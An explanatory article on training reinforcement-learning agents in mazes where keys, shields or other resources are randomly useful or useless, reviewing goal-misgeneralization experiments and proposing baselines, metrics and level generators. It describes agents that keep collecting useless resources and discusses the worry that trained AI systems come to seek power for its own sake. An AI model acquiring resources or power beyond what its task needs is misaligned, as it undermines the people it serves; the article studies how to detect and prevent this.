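# Procedurally randomizing how useful resources are across reinforcement-learning episodes

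## What a standing drive to collect is, and how training can produce one

Procedurally randomizing the usefulness of resources is a proposed way to train and test reinforcement-learning agents. The aim is an agent that gathers things such as keys, tools or money when its task requires them and not otherwise. "Procedurally" means that a program generates each practice environment from random numbers. The worry behind the proposal is that an agent trained only where keys are useful may develop a habit of collecting them, and may keep collecting them where they are worthless.

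Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from numerical rewards. The learner, called the agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring a higher total reward.

### A maze with keys and chests

A mouse moves around a maze of 13 by 13 squares, some of which hold keys and others chests. The mouse picks up a key by stepping on it. If it steps on a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. Opening a chest earns a reward of 1, and nothing else gives any reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built this version for their experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

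A *level* is one generated maze, including its walls, starting square and placement of keys and chests. An *episode* is one run through a level. Here, an episode ends when the mouse has opened as many chests as the number of keys and chests allows, or after 128 steps. The agent's *policy* is its rule for acting, which gives a probability to each possible move in every situation. Training changes the policy by changing the weights of a neural network.

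*Reward* is the number that arrives at each step, and *return* is the total over the episode, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If the mouse opens $m$ chests at steps $s_1, \dots, s_m$, its return is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \gamma^{s_i - 1}.$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so a chest opened at step 20 adds about 0.98 and a chest opened at step 100 adds about 0.91. The agent therefore earns slightly more reward by opening a chest sooner.

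The last basic term is the *value function*, which gives the return an agent can expect from a situation onwards if it keeps following its policy. Picking up a key earns no reward, but a mouse that has just picked one up and will reach a chest in ten steps is in a situation with a value of about 0.99. The key has instrumental value, meaning that it is worth having for what it leads to. From here on, a *resource* is anything the agent can acquire that earns no reward itself. Its *usefulness* in a level is how much acquiring it raises the return an optimal agent can get there, ignoring any return lost in fetching it. In a maze with three chests, a fourth key has a usefulness of zero.

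Philosophers make the same distinction between final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, and instrumental goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes *convergent* instrumental goals, which help with a very wide range of final goals. The usual candidates include resources, self-preservation and information. This is why the key in a toy maze is of interest beyond mazes, as a stand-in for money, computing power or access.

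### Two agents that reward barely separates

A *standing drive* is a learned tendency to acquire a resource that persists when acquiring it does not serve the goal. Suppose two trained agents use keys to open chests. One picks up every key it can reach and opens chests as it comes across them, so it has a standing drive to collect keys. The other picks up a key only when it has a chest left to open. This is need-sensitive acquisition, in which an agent acquires a resource only when the goal requires it and only as much as the goal requires. The term "standing drive" describes behaviour and implies nothing about feelings.

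In a level with three keys and ten chests, the need-sensitive agent takes all three keys because it can use them, while the key collector takes them because they are keys. Chests are plentiful, so both agents soon open three. Their returns may differ a little, since the key collector will sometimes fetch another key when it could have opened a chest first. But opening one chest twenty steps later lowers the return by about 0.02, out of a possible total of nearly 3.

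Training adjusts the policy using only what the agent observed, what it did and what reward followed. Where two policies act alike, the reward is the same for both and cannot favour either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this exact. Write $R$ for the true goal (open chests), $\tilde{R}$ for the other goal (collect keys), and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected return of policy π in level θ under goal $R$. A level is *non-distinguishing* if

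$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, if every policy that is optimal for collecting keys is also optimal for opening chests. Such a level offers no training signal against pursuing the wrong goal well. Their levels with three keys and ten chests meet the condition only approximately, because of the detours.

With ten keys and three chests, the two agents behave differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the need-sensitive agent opens its chests at steps 15, 30 and 45, for a return of 2.91. The key collector gathers all ten keys first and opens chests at steps 95, 105 and 115, for a return of 2.70. Collecting seven unneeded keys lowers its return by only 0.21. If collecting them had taken 130 steps, the episode would have run out and the return could have been zero. The return lost to a standing drive therefore depends on the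 episode length and the discount factor as well as the number of spare keys, and training the drive away requires making that loss large enough to matter.

"Collect keys" is here a *proxy goal*, meaning one that calls for much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize it as a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, with η between 0 and 1. They use this proxy reward to describe how an agent might act after training on the correct reward, and never train on the proxy itself.

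Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied how such an agent behaves in new levels in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define *goal misgeneralization* as occurring when an agent gets low reward in a changed environment because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward. A mouse that moves efficiently through a new maze but collects ten keys and opens no chests fits this definition, whereas one that bumps into walls has merely lost its skill. The reward function is not at fault, since it rewarded only opening chests throughout.

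Under their formal version, a model of goal-directed behaviour must explain the agent's movements better than a model of an arbitrary, unoptimized policy does, and test reward must be low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they do not formally define "low". This is a practical nuisance in a maze where seven useless keys reduce return by 0.21, because the experimenter has to choose the threshold.

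### Why training might favour the key collector

When reward does not determine which of the two agents emerges, Langosco and colleagues attribute the outcome to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to arrive at some solutions more readily than others that fit the data equally well. They expect the proxies agents learn to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they use simpler features or because they are denser, meaning they give more frequent feedback.

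Key pick-ups happen more often than chest openings, even though chests outnumber keys in the training mazes. A mouse that wanders at random picks up a key by touching one square, but to open a chest it has to touch a key's square and then a chest's. Every opening therefore requires an earlier pick-up, while many pick-ups early in training don't lead to an opening. Langosco and colleagues suggest this lower sparsity as one reason an agent may learn to collect keys, though they did not test it separately. Since the environment gives no reward for a key, frequent pick-ups can only shape the policy if something else reinforces them.

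Value estimates could do that. Many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the value function, and use its estimates to judge which actions turned out better than expected. A simple form of the update moves the estimate for each situation towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the next situation. For a mouse with a key, only the square beside a chest gains a high estimate at first. Over more episodes, high estimates spread back along the path, square by square, until the estimate rises when the mouse picks up a key. This is one way to address *credit assignment*, which *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) frames as measuring an action's influence on achieving a goal.

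In a maze with too few keys, a key really is worth nearly a whole chest, so the network is right to value it highly. The problem would arise when the network extrapolates. If every key in training came with a high value, then "more keys, more value" fits all the data, and the network may apply that rule to a tenth key in a maze with three chests.

Some evidence from another game suggests that critics make this kind of error. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. Across 950 images, the critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. But when the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic gave its highest estimates to positions just before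 the wall. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies. A mistaken value estimate for keys would therefore make a standing drive to collect them more likely, but the policy would not necessarily copy the critic's mistake.

The remaining reason is that "go to the next key" is a shorter rule than "go to the next key if you hold fewer keys than there are chests left". The condition is nearly always true in training, so checking it almost never changes what the agent does, and the reward would do little to build or maintain the check. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research on the motives that training might select for, similarly argues that reasoning of the form "pursue this only because it is instrumental" may atrophy if training never uses it. This argument is speculation about far more complex systems and is only an analogy for the maze.

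Simplicity can also favor a rule without a standing drive to collect, such as "fetch the nearest key, then go to the nearest chest," which works well when keys are plentiful. An agent that sees the whole maze might learn this rule easily. An agent that sees only a few squares around itself has more reason to grab any key that comes into view, since it cannot tell when it will see another.

People disagree about whether a standing drive differs from an ordinary instrumental one. The alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout argues that many tasks involve gaining power, that training will repeatedly reinforce the actions which gain it, and that there is a "decent chance" that the reinforced parts of the network come to prioritize power for the AI's own sake. The commenter gwern replied that he could see no difference between this and an instrumental drive. An agent that faces a wide variety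 of tasks should keep some savings even if it can't name their use, much as people buy insurance. I can't dismiss that argument for an agent that sees only part of its environment, because a spare key is then a sensible precaution. But if the agent can see all three chests in a maze and already holds three keys, it has no such reason to walk a long way to a fourth. Testing for a standing drive is worthwhile only in cases like this, where the two accounts predict different behaviour.

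*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses how much harm a related mistake can do, in which the reward function itself rewards a means. In its example, an agent must pass through an intermediate state, with a reward of −1, to reach a goal with a large reward $M$, and after each success it faces a long wait before it can try again. If the faulty reward function assigns even $M/20$ to the intermediate state, the best policy under that function is to stay there forever, and no policy does worse under the true reward. This result depends on the agent being able to reach the real goal only rarely but collect the reward for the means repeatedly. Keys in the maze run out, which limits the damage, but a currency that the agent could earn indefinitely would remove that limit. The analysis covers faulty reward functions, not learned habits, so it applies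 to the key collector only by analogy.

### Barnett's proposal

Matthew Barnett proposed the maze in September 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research. Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit him with the idea of moving an agent from mazes where keys are scarce to mazes where they are not. In his design, the agent trains where chests are abundant, and episodes are short enough that it almost never runs out of keys. Barnett hoped the agent would learn the simple objective of collecting as many keys as possible, because it would nearly always run into a chest on the way to the next key. He then proposed reversing the proportions, and predicted that with many keys and few chests the agent would spend its time on keys and earn no reward. He compared this to humans, who still crave calories that were scarce in the ancestral environment but are now plentiful.

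To rule out incompetence, Barnett suggested a test maze much larger than any in training. An agent that navigated it comfortably and gathered many keys but opened few or no chests would have kept its skill but not the goal of opening chests. He also wanted to compare the trained agent with two hard-coded agents, one built to collect keys and one built to open chests.

Barnett proposed the maze as a way to study mesa-optimization, in which a trained network itself searches for actions that serve some objective. Readers objected that a very simple policy could also collect keys, so the behaviour would not show that the network was searching. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the behaviour from mesa-optimization for the same reason. When they later trained agents in this kind of maze, they found excess key collection but made no claim about mesa-optimization.

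### Randomizing usefulness

Barnett designed his maze to bring the problem out. Randomizing how useful keys are might fix it. The level generator varies whether, and how much, a key helps, so some training levels have a chest for every key and others have keys with nothing to open. When keys have nothing to open, an agent that collects them anyway loses time and therefore return, so training can favour an agent that checks first. Langosco and colleagues did something similar in CoinRun by placing the coin randomly in some training levels, though they varied the position of the goal, not the usefulness of a resource.

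The same levels can also be used as a test. An experimenter can place a finished agent, however it was trained, where keys are useless and count how many it collects. But one set of levels doesn't work well for both training and testing. An agent trained on mazes with too few chests may have learned to stop collecting when it sees few chests, and may keep collecting when keys are useless for another reason, such as every chest being behind a wall. To find that out, the experimenter has to keep at least one form of uselessness out of training.

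## Train a baseline agent for which the resource is nearly always useful

Suppose an agent is trained in mazes where keys help in some episodes and not in others, and it then walks past the keys in a maze full of useless ones. The randomized training may have caused this, but the agent might also have left the keys alone without the randomization. For example, it might have learned to alternate between keys and chests without gathering spares.

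To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter needs a *baseline agent* that trains where the resource nearly always helps and then over-collects in the same test. This agent serves as a positive control, confirming that the test can detect over-collection. Both agents need the same network, algorithm, amount of training and test levels, so that they differ only in how often the resource was useful during training. If the baseline agent also ignores useless keys, the test can't show that randomizing had any effect.

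Two teams published experiments in 2022 that could serve as models for a baseline, one with keys and one with shields.

### Keys and Chests

Langosco and colleagues implemented Barnett's proposal by adapting Heist, from the Procgen suite of procedurally generated video games. They trained the agent only on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests.

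The agent received the game as an image and learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together and limits how much each update can change the policy. Its networks were feedforward, so their outputs depended only on the current image. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels and took about 30 hours on one GPU.

In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The game shows the agent's collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those, leaving chests unopened. This suggests that it had learned to head for anything that looked like a key. The display is also flawed, and a new version could avoid this problem by giving the agent the number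 of keys as a separate input.

Langosco and colleagues describe the learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They acknowledge that other objectives might explain the behaviour in their experiments, but ran follow-up tests of such alternatives only for CoinRun. In the maze, "collect every key, then open every chest" would also fit much of what they saw. Barnett's suggested comparison with two hard-coded agents would have helped here, but they do not report one.

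Their measurements are also limited. They plot the average return during training, and it is much lower in the levels with many keys than in those with many chests, but they give no count of surplus keys. The return could be low because the agent fetches useless keys, heads for the ones in the corner, or navigates poorly in unfamiliar levels. Their description of its behaviour makes the first cause likely, but we can't tell from the curves alone how much each contributed.

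Some of the keys in the test were still useful. In a level with ten keys and five chests, the agent needs five keys, and only the other five have zero usefulness. The experiment therefore tested whether the agent stops collecting keys once it has enough. An agent could fail that test and still ignore keys in a level with no chests.

### Monster Gridworld

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a game in which the resource, shields, can become useless partway through an episode. The agent moves around a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1. The monsters chase the agent, and a collision gives a reward of −1 unless the agent holds a shield, in which case the monster and one shield disappear. The agent can hold up to ten shields. It observes the whole grid and receives the number of shields it holds as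 a separate input. The best policy is to focus on collecting shields while there are monsters and apples once there are none.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, using ten random seeds for each length. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the network's starting weights. Each run lasted at least 3 billion steps, by which time performance had levelled off. They then discarded the best and worst seeds for each length and tested each of the remaining eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps.

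Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps of an episode, so agents trained on 25-step episodes had little experience of a grid without them. In the longer test episodes, trained agents often destroyed every monster, after which shields were useless. The 25-step agents kept collecting shields anyway and gathered fewer apples than the 200-step agents. They still gathered some apples, and Shah and colleagues place their behaviour in the middle of a spectrum from favouring shields only while monsters are present to favouring them always. The team's video page, also called *Goal Misgeneralization*, shows the agents collecting unneeded shields in clips labelled as cherry-picked, and links to randomly selected clips.

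Longer training episodes fixed the problem. The 100-step agents saw grids without monsters during training, and in the test they behaved almost identically to the 200-step agents. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at roughly the rate of an agent that moves at random, which is consistent with stepping on them only by accident.

This result is encouraging for randomizing usefulness, because agents that had experienced useless shields in training stopped seeking them. But Shah and colleagues changed the length of the episodes, not the usefulness of shields from one level to the next. Shields also became useless for the same reason in training and testing, which was that the monsters disappeared, so the result gives no evidence about shields that become useless for other reasons.

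Longer episodes may also have taught the agents that monsters don't return once they are gone. An agent that has hardly ever been in a grid without monsters has had little chance to learn this, and if monsters might return, collecting a few spare shields would be sensible. The 25-step agents may therefore have collected shields out of habit, or because they had too little experience of what happens after the monsters are gone. A baseline gives clearer evidence of a standing drive if the agent has already had experience in training of what makes the resource useless in the test.

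*more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum post in which the team recalls details from memory, describes two early problems in obtaining this result. At first, agents ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. In the published game, each remaining monster has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn. Agents also failed to learn competent route planning, possibly because apples and shields were so close together that planning helped little. The researchers probably solved this by using fewer objects or a larger grid. In a related game for continual learning, where training has no separate episodes, the agent usually didn't even learn to collect shields. The team eventually removed shields from that game, which became Tree Gridworld.

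An experimenter can reasonably tune a game until the baseline agent over-collects, as long as they finalize the settings before comparing it with a randomized agent. Such a baseline shows little about how often agents over-collect in environments that nobody has tuned. Shah and colleagues make the same point about their examples, many of which they designed to produce goal misgeneralization.

### Which goals fit the shield results

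The 25-step agents' training was compatible with several goals, and *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post, lists five. The table shows how well each would do in short training episodes, according to the post, and then what each implies for a grid without monsters.

| Goal | In short training episodes | Once the monsters are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Collect apples | Fails, because monsters catch the agent | Seeks only apples |
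| Collect shields | Fails, because shields earn no reward | Seeks only shields |
| Collect shields and apples | May work well | Seeks both |
| Collect shields while monsters exist, and collect apples | May work well | Seeks only apples |
| Collect exactly five shields, then apples | May work well | Seeks only apples, once it has had five shields |

The post concludes that the agents' behaviour looks most like "collect shields and apples". Other goals could be considered, such as keeping the inventory full. An agent with that goal would also gather surplus shields, but it would stop when it held ten.

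The goal "collect shields while monsters exist" is close to the intended behaviour and fits the 100-step and 200-step agents, but an agent with this goal could still collect too many shields. With one monster left and six shields in hand, it would go after an unneeded seventh, whereas a need-sensitive agent would go for an apple. A grid without monsters cannot tell the two agents apart, because both ignore shields there. Anyone who reuses the game could tell them apart by counting how many shields an agent picks up when it already has one for every remaining monster.

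The post suggests that training produces "collect shields and apples", rather than a more discriminating goal that works about as well, because simpler goals constrain fewer of the network's weights. More of the possible weight settings would then produce the simple goal, so training would be more likely to end up at one of them. The post does not test this idea, but it proposes ways to do so. One is to train a few hundred copies of a network and examine how the solutions are distributed. Another is to set random parts of the network to random values, since a complex goal is expected to rely on more of the network and so break more easily. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things might matter more than how many weight settings produce each goal.

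Tree Gridworld suggests that the order in which agents learn matters. The agent earns a reward for each tree it chops, and new trees grow faster when more are standing. Early in training, agents learned to chop trees however few were left, which usually wiped them out. Much later, they learned to chop mainly when there were seven or more. Further training can therefore remove an indiscriminate habit, provided that the agent keeps meeting situations in which the habit reduces its reward. The 25-step agents in Monster Gridworld rarely met such situations, and they still over-collected after 3 billion steps.

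### Differences between training runs

Shah and colleagues report averages over eight seeds. An average in the middle of their spectrum could mean that every 25-step agent took some surplus shields, or that some agents took many and others almost none. The difference matters for a baseline because, in the second case, whether an agent acquired the drive would have depended on the seed.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found large differences of this kind when they repeated another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments. The agent trains to reach a yellow line in a maze and is then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. Langosco and colleagues had found that it usually went to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their seeds. Most of them strongly favoured the gem, but several navigated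 just as well and favoured neither object. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents favoured the line and others the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute much of this to which colour channel of the image each agent had learned to use. In a separate set of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly favoured a white gem over a yellow line.

Such behaviour is easy to miss with only a handful of seeds. If one training run in ten produces a key collector, eight runs will include none 43% of the time. If a behaviour appears in one run out of 500, even 100 runs will fail to include it about 82% of the time. Discarding the best and worst seeds, as Shah and colleagues did, makes an average steadier but may remove the runs in which the drive is strongest or absent. A study of standing drives should keep every seed and show each one's results separately.

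Running many seeds takes less compute in a smaller environment. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cut a run from about 40 GPU hours to about 40 GPU minutes, mostly by using a 5 by 5 maze in which agents needed far less practice. This reduces 100 runs from 4,000 GPU hours to about 67. They caution that such a simple maze may not be varied enough for agents to learn meaningful generalizations, so a small maze is better for testing how much seeds matter than for settling whether agents over-collect in general.

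Nobody appears to have published a replication of Monster Gridworld as of 2026. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024), a project for a BlueDot Impact course on AI alignment, set out to rebuild Tree Gridworld, which has no shields. The only successor to Keys and Chests from 2025 or 2026 seems to be the 2025 version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who used it to compare ways of choosing training levels. The evidence on shields therefore comes from one team's game, and anyone planning to use it as a baseline should first check that the over-collection reappears.

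### What to record

The most important number is the count that Langosco and colleagues did not give, the number of surplus keys. A pick-up is surplus if the agent already holds at least as many keys as there are chests left to open. If it holds $h_i$ keys just before its $i$-th pick-up, when $c_i$ chests remain unopened, the number of surplus pick-ups in an episode is

$$S = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[h_i \geq c_i],$$

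where the bracket counts as 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In a level with ten keys and five chests, an agent that takes every key makes five surplus pick-ups, whether it gathers all the keys first or opens chests along the way. For Monster Gridworld, $h_i$ would be the number of shields held and $c_i$ the number of monsters left. The count assumes that the agent has the time and a clear route to use what it holds, so levels with unreachable chests need a different one.

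The agent picks up some surplus keys by accident, since a key may lie on the only path to a chest. Ramanauskas and Şimşek dealt with this by building mazes without dead ends, so that an agent could always go around an object it was not seeking. They also put an invisible object in the maze and found that agents stepped on it about 20% of the time on their way to the goal. An experimenter could make the surplus keys invisible and count how many the agent still picks up.

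Barnett's two hard-coded agents can put the count on a scale. Shah and colleagues did something similar for Tree Gridworld, with a score that is 0 for an agent acting at random and 1 for one that always goes for trees. For keys, the equivalent would be

$$a = \frac{S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{chests}}}{S_{\text{keys}} - S_{\text{chests}}},$$

where $S_{\text{chests}}$ and $S_{\text{keys}}$ are the average numbers of surplus pick-ups by the agents built to open chests and to collect keys. If those agents average one and five, a trained agent that averages four has a score of 0.75. The score makes it possible to compare agents across levels with different numbers of keys.

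The record should also show whether the agent kept its skills. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured this by average episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. They warn that an agent may be fully capable in most levels but get stuck in the rest, which could produce a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4, so both are worth recording. In a maze with keys, the time from holding a key to opening a chest would be a better measure than episode length, because collecting surplus keys lengthens the episode even when the agent navigates perfectly. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the agent be capable of the intended task in the test setting, meaning that it could learn the task there much faster than an untrained agent. An experimenter can check this by briefly training a copy of the baseline agent in levels with many keys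 and comparing its progress with that of a new agent.

The image the agent receives is worth checking first, because if the agent ignores a key it cannot see, that is not evidence about its goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that reducing the image to 64 by 64 pixels made the lines in the original maze invisible about half of the time, but the gems only about 20% of the time.

The experimenter should also quantify "nearly always useful" by logging the share of training steps on which another unit of the resource would have been useless. This share shows how much chance the agent had to learn restraint. Saving the agent at regular intervals lets the experimenter check whether over-collection fades with more training, as indiscriminate chopping did in Tree Gridworld. The saved copies should include the critic, since the critic and the policy can learn different proxies.

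The baseline is ready when agents from most seeds navigate well and make clearly more surplus pick-ups than they would by accident. If only a few do, the experimenter can go back and adjust the game's settings, as Shah's team did, or train enough agents to compare how often over-collection appears with and without randomized usefulness.

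## Build levels in which the resource may or may not help

To test whether randomizing usefulness prevents over-collection, the experimenter trains a second agent to compare with the baseline. This agent trains on a mix of levels where keys help and levels where they don't, which requires a program that can generate both kinds and label each level correctly.

The maze with chests needs a change first, because when it contains keys but nothing to open, every policy earns a return of zero and an agent loses nothing by collecting the keys. Suppose instead that the mouse earns a reward of 1 for each piece of cheese it eats. Some pieces lie in the open, and others are in closets with locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears. As long as some cheese remains in the open, fetching a useless key delays a reward.

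### Six ways to make a resource useless

The most direct way is to make the resource do nothing. For example, a level could have only round keys and square locks. The agent can learn from such levels that a key is worth having only if it fits. The other five ways leave the resource working, so an agent could handle all of them and still assume that any key opens any door.

A resource is also useless when the need for it is already met. The mouse might start with a key for every closet, or a lamp might lie in a lit cave. The agent then has to consider what it already has, which it would never need to do at the start of an episode if it always began with nothing.

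When there is a surplus of the resource, the first few units help and the rest do not, as in a maze with four keys and one closet. The usefulness of another key changes during the episode, so the agent has to learn when to stop collecting them and can't just decide once at the start.

In some levels, the agent can reach its goal without the resource. For example, the key opens the closet and the mouse has no keys, but the closet also has a gap in its wall. Similarly, a ravine with a rope beside it might also have a bridge. The agent has to compare two routes to the same thing. The key's usefulness is exactly zero only if the route through the gap is no longer than the route through the door. If the gap adds 20 steps and the discount factor is 0.999, having a key still increases the return by about 0.02 for each piece of cheese that the longer route would delay.

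A resource may not help if too little time remains in the episode. A pickaxe that takes 30 steps to dig a shortcut is useless with 20 steps left. The agent can learn to take the remaining time into account only if it can observe how much is left. A feedforward agent, like the ones Langosco and colleagues trained, would need a clock in the image it receives.

Finally, prices can make a currency worthless. If a gate costs five coins and the level contains only four, none of them helps, but a fifth would make them all useful. The agent has to work out the total before it picks up the first coin, whereas it can decide whether to take surplus keys one at a time. A resource can also be useful but not worth its price. If buying a key subtracts 2 from the mouse's return and the key opens a closet with one piece of cheese, having the key would raise the return by nearly 1, but buying it would lower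 the return overall.

### Make useless pick-ups costly

Training discourages useless pick-ups only if they lower the return. Picking up a key on the shortest path to the cheese does not lower it, so an agent that collects every key gets the same return as one that collects keys only when it needs them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen in their levels with ten keys and three chests, because all the keys may lie on a shortest path through the chests.

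How much a detour lowers the return also depends on the discount factor. Suppose the mouse can eat four loose pieces of cheese at steps 10, 20, 30 and 40, and fetching a useless key first would delay each of them by 12 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, the detour lowers the return from 3.91 to 3.86, or about 1%. With 0.99, it lowers the return from 3.16 to 2.80, or about 11%. If the episode ended at step 45, the detour would also make the mouse miss the fourth piece.

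The experimenter could also give pick-ups a downside by making each one take several steps, letting the agent carry only one object at a time, or deducting a small reward for each pick-up. The deduction should be the same for useful and useless keys. If it applied only to useless keys, the agent could learn directly from the reward which keys to leave alone, and the experiment would no longer show whether varying the keys' usefulness is enough for it to learn this.

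Abdel Sadek's rule ends the episode once the mouse has opened every chest it can, so a level without chests would end before the mouse did anything. The rule also hides any collecting the mouse would do after opening its last chest. A fixed episode length would reveal that behaviour, although pick-ups after the last piece of cheese don't lower the reward and so give no training signal.

### Generate, solve and label each level

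The generator can produce a level in five steps:

1. Draw the condition at random, for example "useful" or "surplus".
2. Place the walls, the mouse, the cheese, the closets and the keys in the same way for every condition, then make the one change that the condition requires. Abdel Sadek and colleagues put a wall on each square with a probability of 25% and place the mouse, keys and chests on separate free squares.
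3. Calculate the best possible return with and without the resource.
4. Reject the level if those returns do not match the condition, or if a useless pick-up would cost too little.
5. Record the condition, the calculated returns and the random seed. The agent never sees this label.

For the third step, let $V_j(\theta)$ be the best return in level θ if there are no keys on the floor and the mouse starts with $j$ keys. If the mouse normally starts with $h$ keys, the usefulness of one more is

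$$u(\theta) = V_{h+1}(\theta) - V_h(\theta).$$

Giving the mouse the key at the start excludes the effort of fetching it, as the definition of usefulness requires. In a surplus level, where there are more keys than closets, the generator should check the first extra key. For coins, it should compare having none with having every coin in the level, since one coin may be useless even if five are useful.

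The cost of a useless pick-up is

$$c(\theta) = V(\theta) - V^{+}(\theta),$$

where $V(\theta)$ is the best return in the level as built and $V^{+}(\theta)$ is the best return among routes on which the mouse picks up at least one key it can't use. If such a key lies on the best route, $c$ is zero and the generator should reject the level.

Exact solutions are practical for small mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed the best return in each level to measure how far an agent fell short of it. Their program finds the shortest distance between every pair of objects, then tries every order in which the mouse could collect three keys and open three chests. When there are three of one object and ten of the other, the number of orders is

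$$6 \times 720 \times 5 = 21{,}600.$$

There are 6 ways to order the three scarce objects and 720 ways to choose and order three of the ten plentiful ones. There are 5 ways to interleave the two sequences so that the mouse always has a key when it reaches a chest. The mouse may step on another object sooner than planned while heading for one, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that this can only raise the return. The best of these orders therefore gives the exact maximum return.

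Loose cheese increases the number of possible orders. Ten objects can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, although in many of these the mouse would reach a door without a key. Dynamic programming would be faster because it calculates the best return once for each combination of position, time left and objects remaining, then reuses that result for every route that reaches the combination.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues labelled their levels by counting keys and chests rather than by using these solutions, and did not check whether the mouse could reach them. They note that a mislabelled level only reduces the training signal. The error would matter more in a test level, because a key counted as surplus might be one the mouse needed.

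### A worked example

Suppose the experimenter wants 10,000 training levels without free routes. The generator makes the levels in pairs. Both levels in a pair have the same walls and the same keys in the same places, but the keys are useful in only one of them. The table gives an example of each kind of pair.

| Form of uselessness | Level with useful keys | Level with useless keys | Training pairs |
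|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Keys fit the locks | Keys fit no lock | 1,250 |
| Need already met | Three closets, mouse starts with one key | Three closets, mouse starts with three keys | 1,250 |
| Surplus | Four keys, four closets | Four keys, one closet | 1,250 |
| Too little time | 15 steps left, a closet within reach | 15 steps left, every closet too far away | 1,250 |
| Free route | Closets without gaps | Closets with a gap beside the door | 0 |

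The 5,000 pairs give 5,000 levels where every key on the floor can help and 5,000 where at least some keys are useless. This even split results from the pairing, and there is no evidence that it is the best proportion for training. The baseline agent can train on the levels where every key can help, plus another 5,000 like them so that both agents see the same number of levels.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the generator might accept a pair of levels only if fetching a key raises the best return by at least 0.1 in the level where keys are useful and lowers it by at least 0.1 in the level where they are useless. These thresholds are arbitrary, but the experimenter should fix them before training.

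The generator also makes 500 pairs with free routes, which the experimenter saves for the final test. A gap is ordinary floor, so these levels contain no unfamiliar objects. The agent has already learned to go through openings in walls, but has never been in a level where an opening made a key unnecessary.

### Remove accidental cues

An agent trained on these levels may learn to avoid useless keys without learning what makes them useless. If the generator made every useless key grey, a rule of ignoring grey keys would earn as much reward as checking whether each key is needed, but the rule would fail when a useless key was yellow.

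Object counts can act as a cue in the same way. The levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated have either three or ten keys, depending on the level type, so an agent could learn to stop after three keys without looking at the chests. In a level with ten keys and ten chests, it would leave seven chests closed. The generator should therefore vary the numbers so that the agent has to compare keys with chests. The number of chests is a legitimate clue to a surplus because it helps determine whether another key is useful.

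A key's position can also indicate whether it is useful, and this cue is easier to overlook. If the generator rejects levels in which picking up a useless key takes few extra steps, the remaining useless keys lie well off the mouse's route. If useful keys may lie anywhere, the agent can then learn to ignore distant keys. Pairing levels prevents this as long as the generator rejects both levels in a pair whenever one fails, because useful and useless keys then lie in the same places.

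How prominent a feature is in the observation also affects what the agent learns. In another maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues rewarded the mouse for reaching cheese that usually lay on a dish. The agent's input was a stack of nine grids, one showing the cheese and six showing the dish. They repeated the dish to encourage the agent to learn a policy based on it. A designer could do the same by accident, for example by giving useless keys a brighter image or an extra input.

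A simple check is to train a small classifier to predict the label from one feature at a time, such as the number of keys, their average distance from the mouse or their colour. If a feature that should be irrelevant predicts the label better than chance, the generator needs fixing.

### Reward only the goal

Adding a small reward for each key, to speed up learning when cheese behind a locked door takes many steps to reach, would undermine the experiment. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.999, fetching a useless key lowered the discounted return by about 0.05, so a bonus of 0.1 per key would make fetching it the better choice. The levels meant to discourage collecting keys would then encourage it, and an agent that collected useless keys would be pursuing its actual reward rather than misgeneralizing from a correct one.

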